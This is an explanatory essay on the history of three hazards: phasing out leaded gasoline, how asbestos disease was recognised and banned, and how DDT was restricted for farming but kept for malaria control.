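In 2002, when 117 countries still used leaded gasoline, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) helped form a partnership of governments, campaigners and oil companies to end its use. The partnership paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, which showed dangerous lead levels in children, and published a study to refute the belief that unleaded fuel damaged engines. Oil engineers helped African refineries convert. Countries whose refineries were not converted could import unleaded fuel, which was by then an ordinary product on the world market.

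The remaining countries took another 15 years. The last manufacturer of tetraethyllead, Innospec, resisted the campaign, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive.

### The scale of the damage and the lead that remains

Estimates of lost intelligence usually combine the change in a population's average blood lead with the change in IQ that studies of children associate with each additional microgram. Needleman and Gee cite a calculation that the fall in Americans' blood lead raised average IQ by five to six points, a gain worth $100 billion to $300 billion for the children born each year. The result depends on how well the original studies separated the effects of lead from those of poverty, and some of the gain came from removing lead from food cans and paint.

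Estimates of deaths are less certain. According to a California State University study cited by UNEP, the worldwide bans prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, including 125,000 among children. UNEP does not explain the calculation. Any such figure depends on estimates of how much gasoline raised people's blood lead and how much that increased deaths from heart, kidney and neurological disease, so errors in the two can compound. The same study's estimate that the bans prevent 58 million crimes a year is even more speculative, because crime has many other causes.

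Lead does not break down, so particles from exhaust are still in city soils, where children can swallow them. The bans apply only to road vehicles. Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* (2022) notes that some small planes still burn leaded fuel, and the 1996 American ban also exempted racing cars, farm equipment and boats.

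## How a disease that takes decades to appear was handled: asbestos

Researchers could compare people with high and low exposure more easily for asbestos than for leaded gasoline. Factory and insulation workers inhaled far more asbestos dust than most people did, while researchers could not find people without lead in their bodies. But asbestos diseases appeared 10 to 40 years after a worker first inhaled the dust. By the time anyone could count the victims of one set of working conditions, those conditions had changed, and companies could reply that their factories were now cleaner.

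### The uses of asbestos and the diseases it causes

Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879. Within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it, according to *Asbestos: from 'magic' to malevolent mineral* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001), a chapter of the European Environment Agency's first volume. By the early 1960s asbestos had over 3,000 uses. Workers wove the fibers into gloves and blankets, wrapped them around boilers and pipes, sprayed them onto steel beams and mixed them into cement for roofs. *Asbestos and disease* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2024) reports that world consumption peaked at around 4.7 million tons in 1980.

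Asbestos insulation saved fuel, and the material's fire resistance probably saved lives. According to a 1919 estimate, theater fires killed 2,216 people in the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos could have saved 95% of them.

The body breaks the fibers down very slowly, so they can remain in the lungs for decades. They cause three main diseases.

| Disease | What it is | Exposure usually needed | Latency |
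|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestosis | Scarring that stiffens the lungs | Ten years or more | Several years to several decades |
| Lung cancer | The same disease that smoking causes | Ten years or more | Usually 20 to 25 years or longer |
| Mesothelioma | Cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, usually fatal within a year | Sometimes only months | About 40 years on average |

### Early warnings and the 1931 regulations

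Lucy Deane's 1898 report, the first warning about asbestos, noted that every unhealthy industry has some old workers who appear to thrive in it, because they are the ones who survived. Only a comparison of death rates could show the real effect, and factory inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to make one. Such survivors falsely reassured people about asbestos for most of the following century. When Gee visited British asbestos factories as a union adviser in the 1980s, workers were still pointing to the healthy retirees who came to the annual pensioners' party.

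In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray examined a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom and that the others had died at about 30. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble to control dust. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. The same year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among female asbestos textile workers.

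The first systematic study came a generation later, after an inquest into the death of Nellie Kershaw, a Rochdale factory worker, and several published cases. *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression* (Merewether and Price, 1930) covered 363 British asbestos workers, about a quarter of whom had asbestosis. The rate rose steadily with length of employment, from zero among those employed for less than four years to 66% among those employed for 20 years or more, which was strong evidence that the dust was responsible.

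The true rate was probably higher, because the study left out people who had already quit because of ill health. The overall figure of one in four also depended on how many recent recruits the factories had, so a company that was hiring quickly would look healthier than an equally dusty one that was not.

In 1931 Britain introduced the world's first asbestos regulations, which required dust control and medical checks and provided for compensation. They covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not protect the men who cut and fitted asbestos insulation on ships and building sites, often in thicker dust. Even in the factories, officials brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

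During the Second World War, American shipyards hired large numbers of people to insulate warships. A medical survey of four naval yards found three cases of asbestosis among pipe coverers and concluded that the job was safe below a certain dust level. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that most of the men had worked with asbestos for less than five years. Merewether and Price had found no disease in people employed for less than four years, so the survey was unlikely to find many cases even if the work was dangerous.

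### Doll's study of lung cancer

In the 1930s, doctors in several countries noticed lung cancer in people with asbestosis. German officials accepted the connection early, and from 1943 Germany compensated workers who had both diseases. Elsewhere, skeptics objected that most of the evidence came from autopsies. Doctors are more likely to request an autopsy in an unusual case, which would exaggerate how often the two diseases occurred together.

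Turner Brothers, Britain's leading asbestos company, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to investigate its Rochdale factory in 1953. Doll identified 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in dusty areas and used the death rates of the whole male population to calculate how many deaths to expect among them. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that 39 of the men had died, against 15.4 expected, including 11 from lung cancer, against 0.8 expected. Their risk of dying from lung cancer was therefore about 14 times that of the male population. With so few cases the exact figure is uncertain, but chance could not plausibly explain the difference. Turner's directors tried to suppress the findings, but Doll published them in 1955.

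All of these men had started work by the early 1930s, before the new dust controls could have made much difference. A man hired in 1933 would have completed 20 years only in 1953, so in 1955 almost nobody had worked under the improved conditions long enough to develop cancer. Nine years later, a further study of the Rochdale workers suggested that the hazard might have been "completely eliminated," but again too little time had passed to know. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna" and consider it a major reason for late action, because companies could make the same argument after each improvement and nobody could refute it for another 20 years or more.

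Smoking made the link between asbestos and lung cancer harder to recognize. It was raising the background rate of the disease, so a case in an asbestos worker no longer looked unusual. A study published in 1979 found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5 and smoking alone by about 10, while the two together multiplied it by more than 50. Many of the deaths among asbestos workers who smoked would not have happened without both exposures, yet doctors often told workers to quit smoking before they told them about asbestos.

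### Wagner's cases of mesothelioma

Mesothelioma was so rare that some pathologists doubted it was a separate disease. In the 1950s C. A. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, South Africa, became worried about how many of his patients had it. *Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 confirmed cases in people aged 31 to 68.

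At first asbestos seemed an unlikely cause, because none of the patients was working in an asbestos mine. They included housewives, farmers, domestic servants and an insurance agent. The researchers traced where each person had lived and worked since childhood, and found that all but one had probably been in contact with blue asbestos, most of them in the hills west of Kimberley where companies mined it. One patient, an accountant who died in 1957 in his mid-thirties, had left the mining town of Kuruman at the age of seven. From 1926 the town had a large asbestos mill within 300 yards of its main street.

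Wagner and colleagues had no comparison group, and in a mining district many healthy people would also have remembered contact with asbestos. But apart from Wagner's patients, nobody had found mesothelioma among 10,000 lungs examined in Johannesburg over five years. A London study soon added a comparison group. About 53% of its 76 mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with 12% of patients with other diseases at the same hospital. Of the mesothelioma patients without such a history, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

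These findings showed that more people were at risk than had been thought. Asbestosis and lung cancer had seemed to threaten people who spent years in heavy dust, but mesothelioma could follow a few months' work or a childhood near a mill.

### Selikoff's insulation workers

Irving Selikoff, a New York chest physician, found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one factory. The company refused to show him its records, so he turned to the insulation workers' union. The union kept accurate membership lists, and its members rarely changed trades.

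Selikoff, Churg and Hammond (1964), in *Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia*, traced through 1962 all 632 men who belonged to two local branches at the end of 1942. They counted each man only from 20 years after his first exposure. To calculate how many deaths to expect if asbestos made no difference, they multiplied the years the men had lived in each age group and period by the corresponding death rate of white American men.

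| Period | All deaths | Expected | Deaths from cancer of the lung or its lining | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–1947 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–1952 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–1957 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–1962 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

In the first five years, the insulation workers died less often than other men. Selikoff and colleagues explained that anyone fit enough for the job in 1942 was healthier than average, since the general population includes people too ill to work. This advantage disappeared within ten years. A researcher who stopped in 1947 and looked only at total deaths could have concluded that insulation work improved health.

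Over the whole period, 45 men died of cancer of the lung or its lining, 6.8 times the expected number. The researchers did not know the dead men's smoking habits, but calculated that even if every worker had smoked at least a pack a day, the rate would have been only about 3.4 times the national average. Another 12 men died of asbestosis, on average 46 years after their first exposure. The insulation often contained only 2 to 20% asbestos, and the men worked with it intermittently, so the danger extended beyond the factories that most earlier researchers had studied.

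By the end of 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. If wide use began around 1900, it took about 30 years to detect the link to asbestosis, 55 to detect the link to lung cancer and 64 to detect the link to mesothelioma.

### Why deaths peak so long after use

American asbestos consumption peaked in 1973 at 803,000 tons. If mesothelioma takes 40 years to appear, the people who died of it in 1973 had inhaled the dust around 1933, when the industry was much smaller. Deaths from exposure in 1973 would come around 2013. An official who judged the danger by current deaths would therefore have badly underestimated it. A complete ban in 1973 would also have seemed to achieve nothing for decades.

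Asbestos imports into what is now the European Union peaked in the mid-1970s. Decades later, mesothelioma killed an average of 2,508 people a year in Britain between 2011 and 2020, and 2,146 in 2024, according to Weightmans' *Mesothelioma deaths continue to fall*, a law firm's summary of government statistics. Deaths began to fall among men before women. *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026*, from the workplace safety regulator HSE, suggests this is because the heavy exposures in male industries such as shipbuilding ended earlier than those in construction.

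### What companies withheld, and what lawsuits changed

Asbestos companies had better information about their workers than anyone else. *An early study of pulmonary asbestosis among manufacturing workers* (1997) reconstructs a 1932 survey in which two doctors examined all 1,140 employees of one manufacturer. They found dust disease of the lungs in 29%, although many of those affected had also worked with other dusts. By about 1949, the industry had two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. Like the lead companies, asbestos firms could delay proof of harm by controlling what outsiders saw. Some governments were secretive too. In New Zealand, a survey in 1969 and 1970 found that 71 of 108 workers were exposed to unacceptable dust levels, and officials marked the report "Not for publication," according to *Banning Asbestos in New Zealand, 1936–2016, an 80-Year Long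 Saga*.

The companies had little financial reason to change while others paid for the damage. Turner's annual profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, but its payments to the widows of workers with asbestosis, for example £1 a week, had barely changed since the 1930s.

In 1973, a US federal appeals court decided *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an insulation worker's lawsuit that *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) credits with opening the modern era of asbestos litigation. Claims forced companies to bear costs that had fallen on workers, families and health services, and trials brought out internal documents that contradicted the firms' public statements. Claims also drove Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, to file for bankruptcy in 1982 while it was still profitable. One of its former directors later argued that honest warnings and serious dust control would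 have saved lives and probably the company as well.

American asbestos consumption fell from 803,000 tons in 1973 to 217,000 in 1983 and 32,000 in 1993, although the country had no general ban. The US Geological Survey's *Asbestos* (2026) cites health and liability issues as the reasons for the switch to other materials. The effect of the lawsuits is difficult to separate from that of workplace rules and public alarm, but liability gave manufacturers a reason to leave the business even if no regulator made them.

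By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed the work was harmful. They needed only a suspicion to refuse, so they could act 12 years before Merewether and Price reported. But the industry later became less cautious, and in the early 1990s pollution claims from the United States, many of them over asbestos, brought the London insurance market Lloyd's close to collapse.

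Compensation is a slow way to correct harmful practices when a disease takes decades to appear. A director who saved money on ventilation in 1950 had probably retired before the claims arrived. Courts also generally require an actual illness, so workers cannot claim for the risk of developing one. People who never worked with asbestos had particular trouble getting compensation. In Britain, people who developed mesothelioma after growing up near a Turner factory won their first cases about 30 years after the London study. In South Africa, people harmed by pollution from the mines can claim only from two trusts, because the law covers only workers (Ndlovu, teWater Naude and Murray, 2013, *Compensation for environmental asbestos-related diseases in South Africa*).

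### The argument for controlled use

As the evidence accumulated, the industry came to argue mainly that people could use asbestos safely if they limited the dust, particularly if they used only white asbestos. White fibers do not last as long in the lungs as blue or brown ones. Some scientists argued that the mesotheliomas among white asbestos miners came from tremolite, a different kind of asbestos that contaminates the ore.

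Setting a safe limit was difficult. In 1969 Britain adopted a standard of two fibers per cubic centimeter of air, based on an estimate that a person who breathed this for 50 years would have a 1% chance of lung scarring, or asbestosis. The estimate did not account for cancer. Julian Peto, an epidemiologist, later argued that about one worker in ten would develop asbestosis at that level. The European Union's newest limit is 0.01 fibers per cubic centimeter, 200 times lower than Britain's 1969 standard.

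The International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in the 1980s that all three commercial types of asbestos caused cancer and that no safe level was known. Blue and brown asbestos are probably still more dangerous than white, fiber for fiber, especially for mesothelioma. However, a combined analysis of lung cancer studies found a smaller difference between types when it included only studies that measured exposure better.

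*Cause-specific mortality among workers in asbestos mining and enrichment factories* (2025), a Russian study of workers who mine and process white asbestos, gives some support to the idea of controlled use. Men with the highest dust exposures had more lung cancer than the regional population. Male factory workers hired before 1975 also had higher lung cancer mortality than the company's other men, but among those hired later the risks were similar, possibly because of better dust control. The workers' overall death rate was lower than the region's, probably because of the selection of healthy people that Selikoff described.

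Even if a modern factory can control its dust, workers may still be exposed when they handle the product later. Roofers saw through asbestos sheets and demolition crews smash them, often without knowing what they contain. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took this problem into account when Canada, then a major producer, challenged France's 1997 ban as a barrier to trade. The WTO ruled for France in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. It found that nobody had shown that controlled use was effective, and that a significant risk to workers would remain.

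### The bans

Denmark banned asbestos in insulation and waterproofing in 1972, eight years after the New York findings. Sweden and the United States banned asbestos spraying in 1973, and Sweden, Norway and Iceland banned most uses in the early 1980s. Demand could recover where governments relied on persuasion. Japan encouraged substitutes from 1975, but its asbestos imports rose again in the late 1980s, according to *Experience of Japan in Achieving a Total Ban on Asbestos*.

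Public pressure moved the British government to act more than once. In 1979, an official inquiry recommended banning blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. The government acted on the inquiry's proposals only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked in an asbestos factory for a few months. It introduced licenses for asbestos work and tighter dust limits in 1984. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998, and it took effect in 1999, 35 years after experts had accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma. The European Union gave its member states until 2005 to ban asbestos.

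A lack of substitutes explains only part of this delay. *The Lancet* argued in 1967 that it would be "ludicrous" to outlaw a material that was often irreplaceable, but some American oil refineries had used mineral wool insulation since the 1940s. Substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg argue that industry cartels and the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the disease, held them back.

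A study for Greenpeace estimated how many people in the Netherlands would have been spared asbestos disease if the country had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, and the study calculated that the earlier ban would have spared about 34,000 of them. The estimate comes from a campaigning organization and depends on assumptions about how fast builders would have switched to other materials. But a large figure is plausible because the disease takes decades to appear, and most of the victims inhaled the fibers after 1965.

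The EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ban because the agency had not shown, as the law required, that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Congress removed that requirement in 2016.

The EPA's 2024 rule bans the remaining uses of white asbestos, including brake parts, gaskets and the diaphragms that some plants use to make chlorine. Together with a 2019 rule against reviving old uses, it will effectively end all use in the United States. A ban on importing raw fiber took effect in May 2024, although the last imports had arrived in 2022. Most of the affected chlorine plants must stop using asbestos by 2029 and the rest by 2036, and the last gaskets, used in handling nuclear waste, must be replaced by the end of 2037. The EPA considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but dropped the plan that July. The Fifth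 Circuit dismissed the challenges to the rule in November 2026, leaving it fully in force. The decision gives little assurance that similar bans will survive in court, because another panel of the same court had recently struck down a comparable EPA rule on its merits, as Judge Engelhardt noted.

### Current production and deaths

The US Geological Survey estimates that mines produced 960,000 tons of asbestos in 2025. Russia mined 310,000 tons, China and Kazakhstan 250,000 each, and Brazil 150,000. World consumption was about 930,000 tons, less than half the level in 2000. Most of it goes into cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia, and Russia probably uses much of what it does not export. Brazil's Supreme Court ruled asbestos unconstitutional in 2017 and upheld the ruling in 2023, but the country's only remaining producer still exports. A state law gives the company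 five years to close once it and the state agree on a plan, which they had not done by September 2025.

Järvholm and Burdorf cite an estimate of 255,000 asbestos deaths a year worldwide, 91% of them from exposure at work. The British total is around 5,000 a year. It includes the 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024, a similar estimated number of lung cancer deaths, and 503 death certificates that mention asbestosis (UKATA's *HSE Latest Annual Work-related Fatalities* (2026)). The mesothelioma count is the most reliable part because that cancer has few other causes. Doctors usually cannot tell which lung cancers were caused by asbestos, so statisticians have to estimate how many were.

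Some of the best evidence that bans work comes from Sweden. Thirty years after the country banned asbestos, researchers found that men who had started work after the ban had a lower risk of mesothelioma than earlier generations.

### Asbestos left in buildings

The bans did not remove the asbestos that builders had already installed. Between 1966 and 1973, a medical student and trainee surgeon who had never worked with asbestos spent four years at the Middlesex Hospital in London, where damaged pipe insulation was shedding blue asbestos into the tunnels between the buildings. He died of mesothelioma at 47, and in 2000 his family received £1.15 million in compensation. Anyone who walks past crumbling insulation can inhale the fibers, and maintenance workers who drill into it may inhale many more.

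Owners of buildings that contain asbestos can remove it or leave it in place. An intact cement sheet releases few fibers, but breaking it up can release many, so careless removal may create a danger where there was little before. If the asbestos stays, someone must record where it is, inspect it regularly and warn every electrician and plumber who comes to work there. This has to continue through changes of owner for as long as the building stands, and the owner will still have to pay for removal before demolition. Early removal makes most sense where the asbestos is damaged or likely to be disturbed. Sound material that nobody needs to touch can usually wait until a major renovation, provided that the records are good.

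European employers must now take steps to identify asbestos before maintenance or demolition, but it will be hard to tell whether these precautions are adequate. Removal jobs are short and dust levels vary from day to day, so a few air measurements may miss the worst exposures. Any resulting mesotheliomas will be few and will appear decades later. Järvholm and Burdorf propose checking the lungs of people born after the bans for asbestos fibers during surgery or autopsy. This could reveal continuing exposure long before deaths from mesothelioma would.

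## How a chemical was banned for one use and kept for another: DDT

When governments restricted DDT, most stopped farmers from spraying it on crops but let health workers keep spraying it on the inside walls of houses, where it kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Governments that banned asbestos, by contrast, generally tried to end every use of it. Crop and forest spraying did most of DDT's damage to wildlife, so a partial ban could prevent much of the harm and keep an important benefit.

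### From mothproofing to malaria control

In 1939 the chemist Paul Müller was looking for a way to protect wool from moths for the Swiss company J. R. Geigy. Berry-Caban's *DDT and Silent Spring* describes how Müller put a little DDT powder in a container with houseflies, which died. He wiped the container clean with a solvent and added more flies, which also died. The invisible trace left in the container was enough to kill them, and this persistence made DDT useful but later also harmful.

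American researchers received DDT in late 1942, when the army urgently needed to control mosquitoes and the lice that spread typhus. The best insecticide they had was pyrethrum, made from flowers that came chiefly from Japan. Invention & Technology's *The Short-lived Miracle of DDT* describes how a government laboratory in Florida compared the two. Researchers taped lice and an insecticide inside a volunteer's sleeve and kept adding new lice until some survived. Pyrethrum killed lice for eight days, and DDT for nearly three weeks. The researchers also sprayed DDT on one of two neighboring ponds and found a week later that mosquito larvae were dying in both, because waterbirds had carried enough of it across. They took this as proof of DDT's power, but it also showed that the chemical could spread beyond where it was applied.

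The Allies captured Naples in October 1943. By one estimate, 90% of its people had body lice. Doctors identified 25 cases of typhus in the first month, 42 in November and 60 in the first half of December. Health teams then blew insecticide powder into people's clothing, treating 1.3 million people in and around the city by the end of January. The epidemic ended that winter, although accounts differ on whether it was under control in January or March. The teams used pyrethrum as well as DDT, so the epidemic's end can't be attributed to DDT alone.

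Malaria control relied on spraying DDT on walls, where female mosquitoes often rest after biting someone. If a mosquito has picked up malaria parasites, they need about 12 days to reach her salivary glands, and only then can she infect another person. A sprayed wall can therefore stop transmission even if it kills her after she has bitten. DDT remains effective on a wall for 6 to 12 months, so workers need to spray only once or twice a year.

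The World Health Organization made DDT the main tool of its global eradication campaign in the 1950s and 1960s. Berry-Caban gives these figures for places that used it:

| Place | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) | 2.8 million cases in 1946 | 110 cases in 1961 |
| Taiwan | Over 1 million cases in 1945 | 9 cases in 1969 |
| India | 10.8% of the population ill in 1953 | 5.3% in 1957 |

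Before-and-after figures can exaggerate DDT's effect. In the United States, malaria was already declining before DDT because of window screens, better drainage and rising living standards. But declines as steep as those in Ceylon and Taiwan are hard to explain without the spraying. Invention & Technology cites an estimate that DDT had prevented five million malaria deaths by 1950.

Müller won the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine in 1948. According to a chapter by Bouwman and colleagues in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, the presentation speech mentioned that some flies were already resistant to DDT, and it described the chemical's persistence as an advantage.

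### How DDT harmed birds

DDT breaks down very slowly. The EPA's 1975 review of its ban found that soil commonly takes ten years or more to lose half its DDT. If half is lost every ten years, an eighth of the original amount remains after 30 years. Rain and wind carry some of it into rivers, lakes and the sea.

DDT hardly dissolves in water but dissolves well in fat, so animals tend to store it instead of excreting it. Its concentration therefore rises at each step up the food chain. Suppose a bird eats 50 times its own weight in worms over a season, and each worm contains one part per million of DDT. If the bird kept all of the chemical, its body would contain 50 parts per million. Real birds get rid of some, but a hawk that eats them still gets food with a much higher concentration of DDT than the worms had.

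Robins at Michigan State University died from eating earthworms contaminated with DDT. From 1954, workers sprayed the campus elms every year to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease. Earthworms ate the contaminated leaves and built up DDT in their bodies. Even robins that arrived two years after the spraying stopped were poisoned. Birds that survive with DDT in their fat can die later, during migration or a food shortage, because they burn the fat and the chemical moves through the blood to the brain.

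The most widespread damage was to reproduction. In the environment and in animals' bodies, DDT turns into a related compound, DDE, which lasts even longer. A bird needs a lot of calcium to build an eggshell, and DDE blocks an enzyme that pumps calcium in the gland that forms the shell. The shells come out thin, and parents crush the eggs when they sit on them. Fish-eating birds of prey, such as bald eagles and ospreys, suffered badly because they feed near the top of a long food chain.

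Observers noticed as early as 1947 that nests of these birds were producing few or no young. In 1945, Clarence Cottam of the US Fish and Wildlife Service had urged caution because so little was known about DDT's effects on living things, and the naturalist Edwin Way Teale had warned that indiscriminate spraying would upset "the economy of nature." They expected damage to wildlife but did not foresee thin eggshells.

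Researchers could not connect DDT to failing nests until they could measure tiny amounts of it in tissue and eggs. Bouwman and colleagues write that advances in analytical chemistry during the 1950s made this possible. These included the gas chromatograph, which separates the compounds in a sample, and the electron capture detector, which James Lovelock invented in 1957. The detector is extremely sensitive to compounds containing chlorine, such as DDT.

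Researchers could measure the shells with existing technology, but they needed eggs from before DDT for comparison, which museums and collectors had kept. Shells collected before the 1940s were thicker than later ones. Old ice served the same purpose in Patterson's research on lead.

DDT's harm was still easier to notice than that of PCBs, industrial chemicals that came into use earlier. People sprayed DDT on purpose, so nobody was surprised to find it in the environment, and it harmed large birds, which many people watch. PCBs did the most harm to seals, which were seen regularly only by fishermen, who considered them pests. Swedish researchers identified PCBs as pollutants only in 1966, in a program that had begun as a search for DDT.

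### Rachel Carson's argument

Rachel Carson was a biologist and popular nature writer who had been editor in chief at the Fish and Wildlife Service. Her book *Silent Spring* (1962) opposed the indiscriminate use of pesticides, but it did not call for a ban on all pesticides or on using DDT against malaria.

Carson argued that spraying large areas harmed more than the pests it targeted. After a campaign against forest insects in New Brunswick, almost all the young salmon in a river system died within days, largely because DDT had also killed the insects they ate. Spraying could also create new pests. In 1956, widespread use of DDT in Montana and Idaho killed the natural enemies of spider mites, and a huge infestation followed.

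She also argued that people were eating the chemical. Distillations' *Loud and Clear* summarizes one of her examples, in which DDT passed from sprayed alfalfa to hens, then into their eggs and the people who ate them. She feared that DDT would cause cancer, but there was little evidence about this at the time.

Her third argument was that heavy use would make DDT useless. When an insecticide kills most of a population, the few resistant insects survive and breed. Carson reported that the number of insecticide-resistant mosquito species had risen from 5 in 1956 to 28 by early 1960. Health agencies were switching from one chemical to another, which she thought could not continue indefinitely. She recommended using pesticides sparingly and combining them with other methods, such as releasing sterilized insects.

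The chemical industry responded fiercely to Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Velsicol, which made two related insecticides, threatened to sue her publisher. Monsanto published an essay imagining a year without pesticides, in which crops failed and diseases spread. Carson had not proposed giving up all pesticides, but critics were right that she said little about the lives DDT had saved. She also sometimes claimed more than she could prove, as when she wrote that chemicals such as pesticides would "most certainly" cause some future birth defects.

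President Kennedy had his science advisers examine the question. They reported in May 1963, and three more government committees followed in 1965 and 1969. According to the EPA, all four recommended phasing out DDT.

### The hearings and the order of 1972

The US Department of Agriculture cancelled many uses of DDT between 1967 and 1970. The Environmental Defense Fund, a new group that used lawsuits to protect wildlife, wanted further cancellations. It obtained a court order that led the EPA to issue notices in January 1971 that it intended to cancel the remaining uses. The agency refused to suspend sales in the meantime. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) recounts that the group sued again and a court told the EPA to reconsider, but the agency again decided not to suspend sales.

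Companies that sold DDT products demanded a hearing, which lasted from August 1971 to March 1972. Testimony from 125 expert witnesses filled 9,312 pages of transcript. On April 25 the hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping the uses that the Department of Agriculture considered essential. On June 14 the EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him.

| Question | Sweeney | Ruckelshaus |
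|---|---|---|
| Cancer in people | DDT is not a hazard | DDT is a potential carcinogen, because it causes tumors in mice |
| Wildlife | The disputed uses do no harm | DDT harms fish and birds, and DDE thins eggshells |
| Cotton | Keep DDT until there are effective replacements | Cancel, because replacements exist |
| Public health | Allow | Allow, with labels restricting DDT to that use |

In his report, Sweeney found that DDT could harm beneficial animals, could harm fish when people applied it directly to water, and became concentrated in food chains, but he thought its value to agriculture outweighed the harm. Defenders of DDT often quote the report as if it had cleared the chemical. Easter, a critic of those defenders, obtained the full report and found in *Ruckelshaus, Sweeney and DDT* (2020) that they had quoted it selectively. Ruckelshaus quoted the report at length and explained where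 he disagreed, though people often claim he ignored it.

The industry and the Department of Agriculture objected that laboratory birds had received unrealistically high doses under stress, and that the link between DDE and thin shells in the wild was only a weak statistical one. Ruckelshaus replied that several kinds of evidence agreed. Birds fed DDE in the laboratory laid thin-shelled eggs, the shells of wild eggs had become thinner since DDT came into use, and scientists had a plausible explanation of how DDE could thin shells.

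The evidence on cancer was weaker. The industry cited studies of workers and volunteers who had taken in large amounts of DDT without apparent harm. Ruckelshaus answered that these studies were too small and too short to detect a disease that takes decades to develop. Larger population studies, like studies of lead, had no unexposed people to use for comparison, because everyone had some DDT in their body.

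He also explained that the EPA had to present evidence of risk and could point to safer alternatives. The companies then had to persuade him that DDT's benefits justified keeping it. This placed more of the burden of proof on the companies than officials had placed on the makers of leaded gasoline in 1925.

Cotton accounted for more than 80% of American DDT use. The EPA's 1975 review estimated that the ban raised the cost of growing cotton by $7.75 million a year, or about 2 cents per American. The cost fell heavily on about 10,000 farms in the Southeast, which each paid over $600 more a year. The main substitutes, organophosphates such as methyl parathion, break down much faster than DDT but are far more poisonous to the people who handle them. The ban shifted some risk from wildlife to farm workers. The review found no large increase in poisonings, but the data were too poor to assess this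 in detail.

The review also reported that new research supported Ruckelshaus's findings on wildlife. The EPA was judging its own decision, so its approval would be weak evidence on its own, but many researchers later confirmed that DDE thins eggshells. A federal appeals court upheld the order in December 1973.

By about 1970, specialists broadly accepted that DDT harmed wildlife, a detection lag of roughly 25 years from the start of wide civilian use. Sweden banned most uses around 1970 and the United States followed in 1972, an action lag of two years at most.

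### The uses left open

The American order allowed DDT for public health, quarantine and export, and for use on green peppers, onions and stored sweet potatoes, where it had no good substitute. The EPA cancelled the last farm registrations on April 16, 1973, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973). Eleven days later it granted a temporary registration for use against a weevil that attacks peas in Washington and Idaho.

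The EPA treated such requests as exceptions that applicants had to justify. In 1974 it let the Forest Service spray DDT against the Douglas-fir tussock moth because there was no effective alternative, but required monitoring and research on substitutes. In one stream researchers studied, the spraying killed almost all the aquatic insects, and their numbers had not noticeably recovered a month later. In 1975 the agency refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton. Health officials continued to use small amounts, for example against fleas that carried plague in California in 1979.

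DDT use under the health exemption released much less of the chemical into the environment than farming had. Around 1970, American farmers put about 10 million pounds of DDT a year on cotton. Treating a house against malaria takes at most about 128 grams a year, so one year's cotton supply could have treated about 35 million houses for a year.

### Did the ban cause millions of malaria deaths?

Some defenders of DDT blame the ban for millions of malaria deaths. This can be true only if the ban kept DDT from countries that needed it and DDT still worked against their mosquitoes.

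The American order did not stop exports. Ruckelshaus wrote that the EPA would not presume to regulate "the felt necessities of other countries." Montrose, by then the only American manufacturer, was fighting the ban in court but confirmed that it could still export DDT. *Patterns and Problems of DDT Formulating, Storage and Use in Developing Countries* (Sobelman, 1973), a talk given on the company's behalf to a United Nations workshop, said that manufacture and export had never been at issue. Montrose was already exporting 70 to 80% of its production, mostly for malaria control, and was willing to expand its factory if necessary. Sobelman added that developing countries generally used less pesticide than they needed because they lacked money.

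The World Health Organization had given up its global malaria eradication campaign in 1969, three years before the American order. One reason was resistance, which researchers had reported in mosquitoes by 1951. By 1972, 19 species that can carry malaria were resistant to DDT. Some mosquitoes could break the chemical down, and others avoided it by resting on outside walls, where nobody sprayed. Eradication was difficult even where resistance was not the main obstacle. In Sardinia, four years of intensive spraying failed to eliminate the mosquitoes.

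Easter claims the opposite, that the ban may have saved millions of lives. Farmers had exposed mosquitoes to large amounts of DDT, so restricting farm use may have slowed the spread of resistance and kept the chemical effective for longer. The mechanism is plausible, but Easter doesn't calculate the number of lives saved. Carson had blamed much of the resistance on house spraying, which the ban did not affect.

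Bans in rich countries could still have led to deaths indirectly, if they discouraged governments or aid agencies from using DDT where it worked. But the order left exports legal, the eradication campaign had already ended, and mosquito resistance to DDT was widespread, so blaming the order for millions of deaths has little basis.

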